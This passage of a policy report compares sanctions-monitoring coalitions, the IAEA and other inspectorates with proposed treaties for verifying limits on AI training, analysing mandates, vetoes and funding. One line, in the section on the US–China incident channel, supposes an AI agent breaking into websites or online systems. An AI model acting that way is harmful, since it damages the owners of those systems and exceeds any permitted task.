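According to the same analysis, politically neutral governments were likely to ignore the MSMT's requests, because enforcement costs money and few of them want to side with the West against Russia and China. Multinational companies were likely to take the requests more seriously, since they fear for their reputations and their access to Western banks. The MSMT's second report fits that prediction fairly well. Six companies contributed to it directly, including Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency, and the freelance marketplace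 Upwork.

38 North's *Assessing the MSMT’s DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* judged the second report one of the most comprehensive accounts of North Korea's cyber activity. It praised the description of how IT workers invent an identity, apply for jobs and move their pay, which could help banks and payment companies recognise them. But the review found that the report treated IT workers too much as an extension of the hackers. In one case, people who were probably IT workers stole $62.5 million from an online game and then struggled to move the money, which suggests they lacked the skills of specialised cyber units.

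The review's more practical criticism was that the report lists many laundering methods without showing how they connect. A bank or government with few analysts would have to work out itself which intermediaries matter most. The United States can do that, but a small country hosting a few North Korean workers may not be able to.

The MSMT has to rely on its members to raise its findings at the UN. It presented its second report in January 2026 at a side event, not a Council meeting (UN Web TV, *Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) 2nd Report Rollout Event*). In May, ten of its eleven members asked the North Korea sanctions committee to take action over 12 ships (Adnkronos, *Japan, Others Demand Implementation of N. Korea Sanctions*, 2026). Russia or China could block any decision by the committee.

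### The charge of illegality

North Korea rejects both the findings and the team's right to make them. After the first report, its foreign ministry said that the MSMT had no legal basis for its existence or aims and was interfering in the affairs of sovereign states, according to TRT Global's *Korea Utara mengecam laporan kelompok pemantau PBB tentang kerja sama militernya*. In January 2026, its UN mission said that the international community could not recognise a body created outside the UN, according to tportal's *UN oformio poseban međunarodni tim za praćenje sankcija Sjevernoj Koreji, Pyongyang bijesan*. Both headlines wrongly called the MSMT a UN body, so news coverage has also contributed to the confusion about its status.

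In September 2026 North Korea accused the team of fabricating the labour report to make normal economic cooperation look illegal (Lee 2026, *North Korea says new sanctions cannot block development, KCNA reports*). It also called the MSMT a US-backed "ghost group" (Hou 2026, *North Korea denounces MSMT as ‘ghost group’ over its overseas labor findings*). 38 North expected Russia and China to call the team illegitimate and politically driven too. Russia had already made similar criticisms of the UN panel.

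The participants reply that the team monitors Council resolutions that still bind every UN member. Japan's UN ambassador, Yamazaki (2026), in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador YAMAZAKI Kazuyuki*, called the team's role crucial after the loss of the panel.

North Korea is right that the MSMT has no UN authority, but that doesn't make it illegal. Governments need no mandate to publish what they know about violations, and a report by itself doesn't compel anyone to act. The sovereignty argument is also weak, because the Council has already banned the arms exports and labour contracts in question. The charge of bias is more serious, because all eleven governments oppose North Korea's weapons programme, and a reader who distrusts them has no neutral member to rely on.

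The participants do not present the MSMT as a full replacement for the panel. When they released the second report, they urged the Council to restore the panel "in the same strength and structure", according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT)* (2025). They repeated the request in September 2026, in the FCDO's *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) on the Report*. The old panel included Chinese and Russian experts, so the eleven participants apparently think UN standing is worth facing those experts' objections again. The panel also had a one-year mandate, and if the Council restored that too, Russia could end the panel again at the next renewal.

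### When a coalition is an adequate substitute

A coalition works best when the rules it monitors stay in force without a renewal vote. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) can measure conduct against the UN sanctions on North Korea, which have no end date. A similar group on Mali would have had no UN sanctions left to monitor after Russia vetoed their renewal in 2023.

The evidence also has to be available to the coalition's members. Satellites can photograph ships, companies can follow stolen cryptocurrency, and investigators can examine missile debris in Ukraine. North Korean workers inside China are much harder to count without Chinese cooperation, which helps explain why the highest estimate is three and a half times the lowest. A coalition would be a poor substitute for inspectors who need to enter a laboratory or a military base.

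A coalition's members must also be able to act on what they find. The United States and the EU can punish some violations without the Council by freezing assets and cutting companies off from American and European banks. A coalition of eleven small states could do much less with the same evidence.

Outsiders also need a way to check the findings. The MSMT could get closer to the panel's standard by publishing more of its methods and asking experts from uninvolved countries to review drafts. Neither step would require a UN vote, though members might have to share intelligence they would rather keep secret.

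Finally, the team depends on its members continuing to contribute. 38 North doubted whether President Trump would support it, given his friendly statements about Kim Jong Un. The American sanctions of October 2026 suggest he had not abandoned it by then. But a future deal with North Korea could change that, and the United States could stop supplying information without casting a veto or waiting for a renewal date.

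## Permanent inspectorates and the proposals for AI verification bodies

A coalition such as the MSMT can't send inspectors into a building if the host government refuses, but a treaty can oblige its members to let inspectors in. If the treaty has no end date, the inspectorate continues until its members agree to close it, so there is no renewal to veto. Members still vote on its budget and leadership, and any of them can leave the treaty.

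The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons, has existed on these terms since 1957. People who want an international body to verify limits on AI often take it as their model.

### How the IAEA makes decisions

*The Statute of the IAEA* has no expiry date and gives no member a veto. Each member has one vote in the General Conference. The 35-seat Board of Governors carries out most of the agency's functions. Some of its seats go to the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and the Conference fills the rest by election.

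| Decision | Who takes it | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | Board, then Conference | Two-thirds of those voting |
| Appointing the Director General for four years | Board, then Conference | A majority, though the Board has asked for two-thirds in practice |
| Finding that a state broke its safeguards obligations | Board | A majority of those voting |
| Suspending a persistent violator | Conference, if the Board recommends it | Two-thirds of those voting |
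| Amending the Statute | Conference, then national governments | Two-thirds of those voting, then acceptance by two-thirds of all members |

If all 35 Board members vote, at least 12 must vote against a budget to block it. The five permanent members of the Security Council all sit on the Board, but together they would still be seven votes short.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA Board of Governors voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Russia and China cast two of the three votes against, either of which would have been a veto in the Security Council.

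Majority voting doesn't protect the agency from members that pay late. The agency's main penalty for arrears, like the UN's, is to suspend the member's vote.

### Where inspectors get their right of entry

The IAEA Statute lets the agency apply safeguards, meaning inspections and checks on nuclear material, to its own projects or when states ask for them, but it does not by itself require a country to accept inspections. For most states, that obligation comes from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970. Members without nuclear weapons must sign a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, and that agreement lasts as long as the state stays in the NPT.

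The NPT required a conference after 25 years, at which a majority of members would choose between extending the treaty indefinitely and extending it for one or more fixed periods. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely. This procedure was much safer than a Security Council renewal, because no single state could block the decision and ending the treaty was not one of the choices.

The Statute gives inspectors access "at all times to all places and data" that must be under safeguards. The agency picks them after consulting the state, and its staff may not take instructions from any government. The safeguards agreements are more restrictive because they let a state object to individual inspectors. Iran did this in September 2023, withdrawing its acceptance of several of the most experienced ones. The agency could still send other people, but the UN's Iran panel had nobody available.

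North Korea went much further. In the early 1990s the IAEA demanded a special inspection there after receiving intelligence about undeclared plutonium production, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, recall. North Korea refused. The Board reported the matter to the Security Council in 1993, and the Council urged North Korea to comply but imposed no penalty. North Korea left the IAEA in 1994, expelled its inspectors at the end of 2002 and announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003. The Board reported it to the Council again the next month, but the Council imposed no sanctions until 2006. (India, Israel and Pakistan also built nuclear weapons, but they never joined the NPT.)

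The IAEA outlasted that dispute and still reports on North Korea, but it must do so from outside the country. Its own penalties are weak and matter little to a state that has already decided to leave. The Board can cut off technical help and ask for the return of material the agency supplied, and the Conference can suspend a member's rights.

The IAEA's Board must report any non-compliance to the Security Council, and stronger enforcement depends on the Council. A permanent member can therefore block punishment for a violation, even though it can't stop the IAEA from finding one.

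### Monitoring nuclear tests before the treaty is in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. It can take effect only when 44 named states have ratified it. At the end of 2023, nine of those ratifications were missing, including those of China and the United States. Russia became the ninth state on that list in November 2023, when it withdrew its ratification.

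Monitoring for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty went ahead even though the treaty is not in force. In November 1996, the states that had signed it set up a Preparatory Commission to build its verification system in advance. The commission continues until the treaty is in force and its members have held their first conference, so the governments that keep the treaty out of force also keep the commission in existence.

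The monitoring system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has about 300 stations and laboratories around the world. The stations detect vibrations in the ground, sound waves in the oceans and the air, and radioactive particles. They picked up all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017.

The commission has much less power than the treaty would give it. It can't inspect a suspected test site until the treaty is in force, and it leaves governments to judge whether an event was a nuclear test. The countries that host the stations can also withhold data. In August 2019, after a fatal explosion at a Russian missile test site, several Russian stations that measure radioactive particles stopped sending data. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said that sharing the data was voluntary.

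This arrangement would work poorly for AI. A nuclear explosion sends a signal across borders, so neighbours can detect it without the tester's help. A data centre's power use may reveal its size, but not whether its chips are being used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions. Scher and colleagues think that inspectors will need physical access to the chips, at least at first.

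### From an "IAEA for AI" to a full draft

In May 2023 three leaders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, suggested that the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. They wanted an international authority that could inspect systems and require audits. They did not say in their short proposal who would vote in the authority, who would pay for it or how long it would last.

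*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) noted that few people had tried to write concrete proposals. Its draft treaty borrows principles from the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention, and would halt dangerous AI development worldwide by capping the computing power used for training.

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) went into much more detail. MIRI is an American research organisation that thinks superintelligence built with present methods would probably end in catastrophe. Its *Summary* (2026) describes their report as over fifty pages long. The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* presents a related text as a treaty, titled *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*.

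The agreement would prohibit any AI training run that uses more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs. Some existing models exceeded this limit, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, whose training used about four times as much. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval, and smaller ones would not. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. The agreement would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence or make cheating harder to detect.

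An Executive Council would run the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. A Coalition Technical Body under the council would track chips, monitor their use and propose changes to the rules.

| | IAEA | Test ban commission | Scher and colleagues' draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Statute, plus a safeguards agreement with each state | Resolution of the treaty's signatories | An agreement led by the United States and China, open to other states |
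| Duration | No end date | Until the treaty is in force and its members have met | Meant to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous |
| Who decides | Board and Conference, by majority or two-thirds | Signatories, by consensus if possible, otherwise two-thirds on matters of substance | Executive Council, by consensus |
| Who pays | All members | All signatories | Members of the Executive Council |
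| Who chooses inspectors | The agency, but a state can object to individuals | No inspections yet | The United States and China for training runs; the accuser and the accused for suspected sites |
| Role of the Security Council | Receives reports of violations | None before the treaty is in force | Parties can appeal to it before taking drastic action |

Scher and colleagues write that their Executive Council emulates the IAEA's Board of Governors, but the resemblance is slight. The Board has 35 members and can outvote any one of them, while the council has two members and decides by consensus, so each has a veto.

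### What happens when the United States and China disagree

The draft has no renewal date, but several of its rules still require both countries to agree. If they disagree, the outcome depends on each rule's default.

| Decision | Result if one of the two refuses |
|---|---|
| Approving a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | The run can't start |
| Changing the training limit permanently | The old limit stays |
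| Keeping an emergency change for more than 30 days | The change lapses |
| Inspecting a suspected site | No inspection |
| Adopting the budget | The article on governance provides no fallback |
| Appointing the head of the technical body | The article on governance provides no fallback |

The rule on training runs favours caution because it would let either the United States or China prevent a run. Inspectors from both countries would have to be at the facility and approve the run in writing.

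The emergency rule works the other way. The head of the technical body could tighten a limit at once if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would end after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. Suppose researchers discover a method that makes training runs of 10²³ FLOP dangerous, and the head lowers the limit to that level. A government whose companies want to use the method could simply withhold its approval for a month, and the limit would return to 10²⁴. This is a small reverse veto inside an agreement that has no expiry date. (The draft also lets either country veto the technical body's decisions in general, and it isn't clear whether they could cancel an emergency change within the thirty days.)

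An unchanged limit becomes looser over time, because better methods let developers get more from the same computing power. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third of its previous level each year. At that rate, after three years a permitted run of 10²⁴ FLOP could produce a model that would have needed 27 times as much computation at the start. The restrictions on research are meant to slow this improvement. If they failed, the technical body would have to keep lowering the limit, and either government could refuse each time.

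The weakest default applies to suspected sites. The Executive Council would have to approve each "challenge inspection" by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. After approval, the country would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in, and each country could face at most 20 such inspections a year. Scher and colleagues took the idea from the Chemical Weapons Convention but reversed its default. Under the Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. No state has ever requested one, so nobody knows how well that rule would work.

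The draft partly makes up for this by letting the United States and China check on each other without the Council's approval. Each would do its own verification using satellites and other intelligence, and the technical body would have to give both countries everything it learned. Neither could lawfully interfere with the other's satellites or hide activities from them. All parties would have to protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. This monitoring could continue through a deadlock in the Executive Council, but intelligence agencies would still have to infer from outside what was happening in a closed building.

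### Why the draft gives both countries a veto

The case for the vetoes is that an agreement would fail if either country stayed out. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused AI development alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. They also think that fewer decision-makers would make the agreement easier to adapt. Neither government would likely join a body in which others could outvote it on its own security.

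That argument is convincing for new restrictions but weaker for inspections, because the two members with vetoes are also the countries that most need watching. Russia ended the North Korea panel while the panel was looking into Russia's arms purchases. Under this draft, an accused government could refuse an inspection directly, without waiting for a renewal.

The same problem could affect findings that a party has broken the agreement. The draft requires consensus for all "proactive" decisions by the Executive Council but doesn't define the word. If these findings count as proactive, the Council could not find either the United States or China in violation without that country's consent.

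The funding would also depend on very few governments. While the Executive Council had only its first two members, they would pay the whole regular budget. If they split it evenly, a late payment by either one would delay half of the body's income. At the UN, American arrears alone have caused a serious cash shortage.

### Enforcement without the Security Council

Scher and colleagues' draft gives the Security Council a much smaller role than the IAEA's Statute does. The draft's Executive Council could demand more monitoring, order a violator to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which include sabotaging computer systems, seizing chips and bombing data centres.

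A country could also take such action by itself, against a party or a non-party, if it had credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence. It would normally have to try sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council first, except in an emergency. The action would have to be necessary and proportionate, and the country would have to publish its reasons and the conditions under which it would stop.

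This avoids the veto, but the legal basis is doubtful. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". States disagree about how far that right covers an attack that has not yet happened, and training an AI model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. Parties could agree not to retaliate against each other, but they could not waive the Charter rights of a country that never joined.

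The Executive Council would review each action afterwards. If the review also required consensus, the United States or China could veto a finding that its own strike was unjustified, having carried out the strike without being subject to the Security Council's veto.

None of this is close to adoption. When their paper appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026, Scher and colleagues still wrote that the political will did not exist. They propose starting with confidence-building and transparency measures and working up to the full agreement.

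### What exists in late 2026

The UN has a scientific panel on AI, and the United States and China have agreed to hold a dialogue. Neither verifies anything.

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, in resolution 79/325. The Assembly appoints its 40 members on the Secretary-General's recommendation. They serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and produce an annual report on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. Their work excludes military uses, and their findings are meant to inform policy without prescribing it.

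The General Assembly created the panel, so no permanent member of the Security Council can veto it. But its members can't enter a data centre or compel a company to hand over information. Their role is more like that of the scientists who assess climate change for governments than that of IAEA inspectors.

The US–China dialogue began with an agreement between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. In September they met in Washington and added a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

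The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control. A week later, neither government had publicly said who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

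Even a working channel would rely on each government to report its own incidents. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to report to each other. He thought a likely trigger for an alert would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other online systems in either country. A government that missed such an incident, or wanted to hide it, would send no alert, and the other side would have no inspectors to find out.

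Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said the September results might be close to the most that current relations allow. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In its account of the talks, China promised more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The United States had tightened restrictions on China's access to AI technology only days before.

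The United States and China also disagree about whether there should be global AI rules. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). China wants the UN to have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. If that role meant an inspectorate with a Security Council mandate, the inspectorate would be subject to the veto from the start.

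## Drafting the mandate of an AI verification body

The drafters of an AI inspectorate's mandate have to settle eight things: its legal basis, its term, what happens when the term ends, who can end or change it, its funding, its appointments, its access to evidence, and what happens to its work if it closes. No such body exists yet, so any lesson from the UN cases is an inference from another field.

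### Legal basis

A Security Council resolution could bind every UN member, including states that had refused to sign anything. But any permanent member could veto it or, if it had an end date, veto its renewal, as Russia did with the North Korea panel. The General Assembly could create a body by majority vote but could not require states to open their data centres.

A separate treaty is the best basis for a body that needs to enter buildings, because it can oblige its members to admit inspectors and its drafters can choose the voting rules. But it binds only the states that join, and it takes time. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that the IAEA's model agreement on inspections came thirteen years after the agency's founding. In the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention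 because it feared losing trade secrets, and that treaty still has no inspectorate. AI companies would probably raise the same objection.

### Term and default

Governments agree most easily to one-year terms. The OSCE's observer mission in Ukraine had one-year terms, and Russia blocked its renewal in 2022 although Ukraine and the overwhelming majority of other members wanted it to stay, according to Norway's *On the extension of the mandate of the Special Monitoring Mission* (2022).

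A longer term postpones the problem. New START, the American-Russian treaty on nuclear weapons, ran for ten years. The two governments extended it by five years only days before it was due to expire, but Russia later suspended its participation, and the treaty has now lapsed. Another option is to set no end date. The Chemical Weapons Convention has none, though Article XVI lets any member leave on 90 days' notice.

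*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends a five-year term for an agreement that caps the computing power used in training. During those years, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could agree to extend the term by two years or let the agreement end. One party could therefore end the agreement by refusing both the conditions and the extension, unless the drafters adopted Finke's alternative of requiring only some of the parties to consent.

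Finke also describes two drawbacks of a fixed term. AI developers who expect the agreement to lapse can spend its last months preparing to train larger models, and anyone who wants it to end knows when to lobby.

The cap and the inspectorate don't need to expire at the same time. The sanctions on North Korea remained in force after the mandate of their monitors ended. An AI treaty could do the reverse, so that if the cap lapsed, inspectors would still report who was training what. Some governments would then ask why they should admit inspectors when there was no limit left to check, so the treaty would have to make reporting an obligation that doesn't depend on the cap.

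If the mandate has an end date, the drafters must also choose whether it lapses or continues when renewal fails. Majority voting alone does not make a lapse unlikely. In October 2021 the UN Human Rights Council, where nobody has a veto, voted 21 to 18 against extending the mandate of its experts on abuses in Yemen for two years. The draft resolution was the first the Council had rejected since its founding in 2006, and campaign groups blamed Saudi pressure, according to *UN rights council drops Yemen abuses probe*. The International Commission of Jurists had asked for a mandate of several years or one with no end date, according to its *Yemen* (2021).

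If the Yemen mandate had continued unless two-thirds of those voting chose to end it, the experts would have stayed, because the opponents had only 21 of the 39 votes, or 54%. If a simple majority could have ended the mandate, the same votes would still have closed it. An open-ended body therefore also needs a high threshold for closure.

### Who can end or change the body

If closing the body requires unanimity, one government can keep it running even when it is useless, much as the United States could keep the embargo on Iraq in place. A simple majority rule exposes the body to the kind of lobbying that campaign groups alleged over Yemen. Requiring a qualified majority, such as two-thirds or three-quarters, avoids both problems fairly well in a large organisation.

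Two published draft AI agreements share much of their wording but have opposite voting rules. Scher and colleagues' version gives the United States and China a veto each. Article III of the If Anyone Builds It treaty sets up a council of fifteen, with five seats for the permanent members of the Security Council, and lets a majority decide almost everything, so no single government could stop an inspection.

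The drafters should also decide whether a state can vote on its own case. Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, neither the accuser nor the accused votes on whether to stop a challenge inspection. If the inspection goes ahead and the request is found to be abusive, the accuser may have to pay for it. Russia's veto of the North Korea panel's renewal suggests that barring states from voting on their own cases would matter a great deal for AI.

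### Money and appointments

| Option | In its favour | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary contributions | Quick to set up, with no argument about shares | By July 2023 donors had covered 12.4% of the UN's plan for Syria that year |
| Assessed dues with a yearly budget | Every member owes a fixed share | American arrears left UN inquiries without staff |
| Assessed dues with a longer budget and a reserve | Fewer votes, and time to deal with a late payer | The reserve eventually runs out |
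| Members approve each expert by consensus | Members are more likely to accept the findings | The Iran panel never had any experts |
| Members elect a head, who hires the inspectors | Nobody can keep every post empty | Iran rejected several experienced IAEA inspectors in 2023 |

The OPCW moved towards longer budgets when its members adopted their first two-year budget, for 2022 and 2023, by 102 votes to 12 with 18 abstentions, according to The Trench's *OPCW*. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article VIII*, the members choose the Director-General, who is responsible for appointing staff and may not take instructions from any government.

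An AI treaty could copy this and add two fallbacks. The previous year's budget would continue if members failed to adopt a new one, and the head of the verification body would stay in office until members chose a successor.

### Access and data

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) treats many possible rules on large-scale AI as much the same problem for inspectors, who must find out which models, code and data a developer used before they can test them. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges without being able to build a bomb, but anyone checking what an AI system can do must be as capable as whoever or whatever they are checking, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026). A cap on computing power avoids part of this difficulty, because inspectors can count chips and hours.

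There are three ways to handle the evidence:

- **Inspectors read it on site and take nothing away.** Scher and colleagues' draft forbids inspectors to remove data or storage devices. This protects trade secrets, but the suspect keeps the evidence.
- **Inspectors take copies.** The evidence is safer, but a thief who broke into the archive could steal the most advanced models in the world.
- **Inspectors take a cryptographic fingerprint.** This is a short code computed from a file, which changes if anyone alters the file. It reveals almost nothing about the contents and can later expose tampering, but it can't restore a deleted file.

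The third option, with a sealed copy on site that neither the inspectors nor the host can open alone, looks like the best compromise.

The mandate also needs a default rule for access. The obvious model is the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which a challenge inspection goes ahead unless a large majority votes to stop it. That rule is untested, and Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, called such a request "uncharted territory". A voting rule also cannot force a state to admit inspectors. When Syria refused to admit the OPCW's investigators, the Executive Council expressed deep concern and demanded full cooperation, according to HSToday, but Assad's government never let them in.

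### If the body closes

Drafters can easily overlook a verification body's files. The Chemical Weapons Convention's article on duration and withdrawal doesn't mention files, and the equivalent article in Scher and colleagues' draft doesn't name a custodian for them.

The mandate should name a custodian, such as a neutral state or another international organisation, to take the body's files if it closes. This would be better than destroying them, which would please companies, or dividing them among governments, which would give each government the others' secrets. The mandate should also let staff finish open investigations during a fixed period after closure. After the Mali panel closed, the Council had no panel left to trace the money behind armed groups there.

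This clause would probably matter more for AI than it did in the UN cases. Even the OPCW, with its own laboratories, took nineteen months to resume the work of the Joint Investigative Mechanism. A training run leaves fewer traces outside the building than an arms shipment or a chemical attack, so a replacement body would depend heavily on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers.

### Five states and an investigation in year four

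Suppose five states, A to E, agree to check all training runs above a certain size. A and B own most of the chips, and B pays 30% of the budget. The agreement takes effect on 1 January of year one. On 1 September of year four, inspectors find that a data centre in B has used far more electricity than its declared runs needed, and they open an investigation. The raw logs stay in the data centre, while headquarters holds the inspectors' reports and a fingerprint of each log.

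Under **yearly renewal by unanimity**, B can vote no in December and end monitoring in all five states on the 31st. B may not even need to vote. It can offer to renew if the others drop the investigation, and they may accept, because a lapse would also end their inspections in A. The Security Council's talks on Syria and Lebanon suggest that such bargaining is likely, though this is an inference.

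If the mandate continues unless four of the five states end it, B needs three other governments to close the body. B can still withdraw or stop its contributions, which are voluntary in this design. If the treaty requires twelve months' notice, B must admit inspectors until 1 September of year five. With the four months that Finke recommends, B could leave on 1 January of year five, one day after the mandate would have lapsed under yearly renewal. With a short notice period, removing the renewal vote may therefore add little monitoring in B, although monitoring would continue in the other four states.

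**A permanent body with fixed reviews and assessed dues** has a treaty with no end date, and withdrawal again requires twelve months' notice. The five can close the body only by unanimous agreement, and B's dues are a legal debt. If B refuses to pay, a reserve worth half a year's spending could replace B's 30% for twenty months, until about May of year six. The inspectors could then finish their work, provided B lets them in.

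| | Yearly renewal by unanimity | Continues unless four of five end it | Permanent body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can end all monitoring | Any one state | Any four states | All five together |
| Earliest lawful end of monitoring in B | 31 December, year four | 1 September, year five | 1 September, year five |
| What B can do sooner | Trade its vote for an end to the investigation | Stop paying, or lock out inspectors in breach of the treaty | Lock out inspectors in breach of the treaty |
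| Evidence that survives | Reports already sent to governments; fingerprints only if someone keeps them | Reports and fingerprints, while the body can afford to keep them | Reports and fingerprints, with staff to use them |

B controls the raw logs in every design and could delete them the day the investigation opened. The fingerprints would show that the files had existed, and their absence would be grounds for suspicion, but only copies outside B's control would preserve the contents.

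In a group of only five, a two-thirds majority takes four votes, so B and one ally could block a budget. If B could not vote on matters connected with its own case, three of the remaining four votes would be enough, and the ally could not block a decision alone.

### Reviewing the methods without a vote on the body

AI changes quickly, so governments have good reason to want frequent votes. Members can use those votes to revise the inspection rules while the inspectorate stays in place. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Inspection rules written before such a change could be badly out of date after it.

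Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention makes the main text very hard to amend but lets members change technical details in the annexes more easily. If the Executive Council recommends a technical change, it passes unless a member objects within 90 days. An objection sends the proposal to the full Conference, which can adopt it by a two-thirds majority. If the Conference rejects it, the old rule stays and inspections continue. This procedure doesn't cover the rules on challenge inspections, so nobody can weaken them as a technical change.

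The procedure has worked even between opponents, but slowly. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed a change to the list of chemicals on 16 October 2018, according to a text published by the Government of Canada. Members adopted it in November 2019 together with a Russian proposal, and these were the first changes ever made to the list, according to China Daily. A change normally takes effect 180 days after members receive notice of its approval, so the process would take about nineteen months from proposal to effect. If the computation needed for a given AI ability keeps falling to a third each year, a training run of fixed size could achieve at the end of that period what would have taken nearly six times as much computation at the start.

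An AI treaty would need shorter deadlines. In the five-state example, suppose developers in B start splitting large training runs across several data centres in year three to keep each part below the reporting size. The technical staff propose counting work across linked sites as one run and give members thirty days to object. B objects, loses the vote four to one, and the new rule applies. If only three states had supported the change, the inspectors would have kept working under the old rule. If the mandate had needed yearly renewal, B could have refused to renew it unless the others dropped the proposal.

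The treaty also needs a default for emergency changes. In both AI drafts, these changes lapse after thirty days unless the council approves them, by consensus in one draft and by majority in the other. The treaty could instead keep them in force unless a majority voted them down. A zealous official could then stop harmless work for a few weeks, but that seems a smaller risk than letting a dangerous method back into use because members could not agree.

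Members should still review the whole system on fixed dates. *Article XIV* of the If Anyone Builds It treaty provides for a conference every three years, as does Scher and colleagues' draft, while members of the Chemical Weapons Convention hold one every five. To keep these conferences from turning into renewals, the treaty should say that the body and its current methods continue if a review ends without agreement.

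### Why the major powers might refuse

The most serious objection to a permanent inspectorate is that the United States and China may never create a body they cannot end. Scher and colleagues accept that powerful states will join only if an agreement suits their security and economic interests. Finke adds that governments are likely to change their minds about AI faster than about most subjects, so they will want a way out, and that a government without one is more likely to cheat.

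In the talks on the Council of Europe's AI treaty, the United States and its non-European allies wanted to let states take alternative measures instead of being directly bound by the treaty's rules. The EU gave way because the Americans might otherwise have left the talks, according to The Loop's *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us about global AI*. The concession mainly concerned private companies. The same compromise would not work for an inspectorate, because private companies carry out most large training runs.

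The permanent members might refuse to accept an AI verification body that none of them could close. This objection is serious but not decisive, because all five joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has no end date and gives none of them a veto over inspections. They accepted these terms because they could withdraw. But chemical weapons mattered less to their power than AI is likely to, so their consent then is only weak evidence that they would consent again.

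Leaving also does more damage when so few countries own most of the chips. The OPCW could lose one large member and still have most of the world to inspect. If A or B left the five-state agreement, the others would have little reason to keep limiting themselves. Scher and colleagues would require a departing state to give up or disable its large chip clusters during its twelve months' notice, which goes beyond the earlier treaties they found. A major power that worries about being trapped would probably refuse to sign a treaty with that requirement.

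A more acceptable compromise would let A and B close the body only together. If both wanted to stop, the agreement would be finished anyway. A state that alone was under investigation would need its main rival's consent to end the monitoring. Each could still withdraw on twelve months' notice, with inspections continuing throughout the notice period.

If either country insisted on an expiry date, the drafters could offer a long first term and let the staff finish any investigation still open when that term ended. With a five-year term, the inspectors in the example would have sixteen months to investigate B before the mandate expired. A one-year extension for open cases would give them twenty-eight months.
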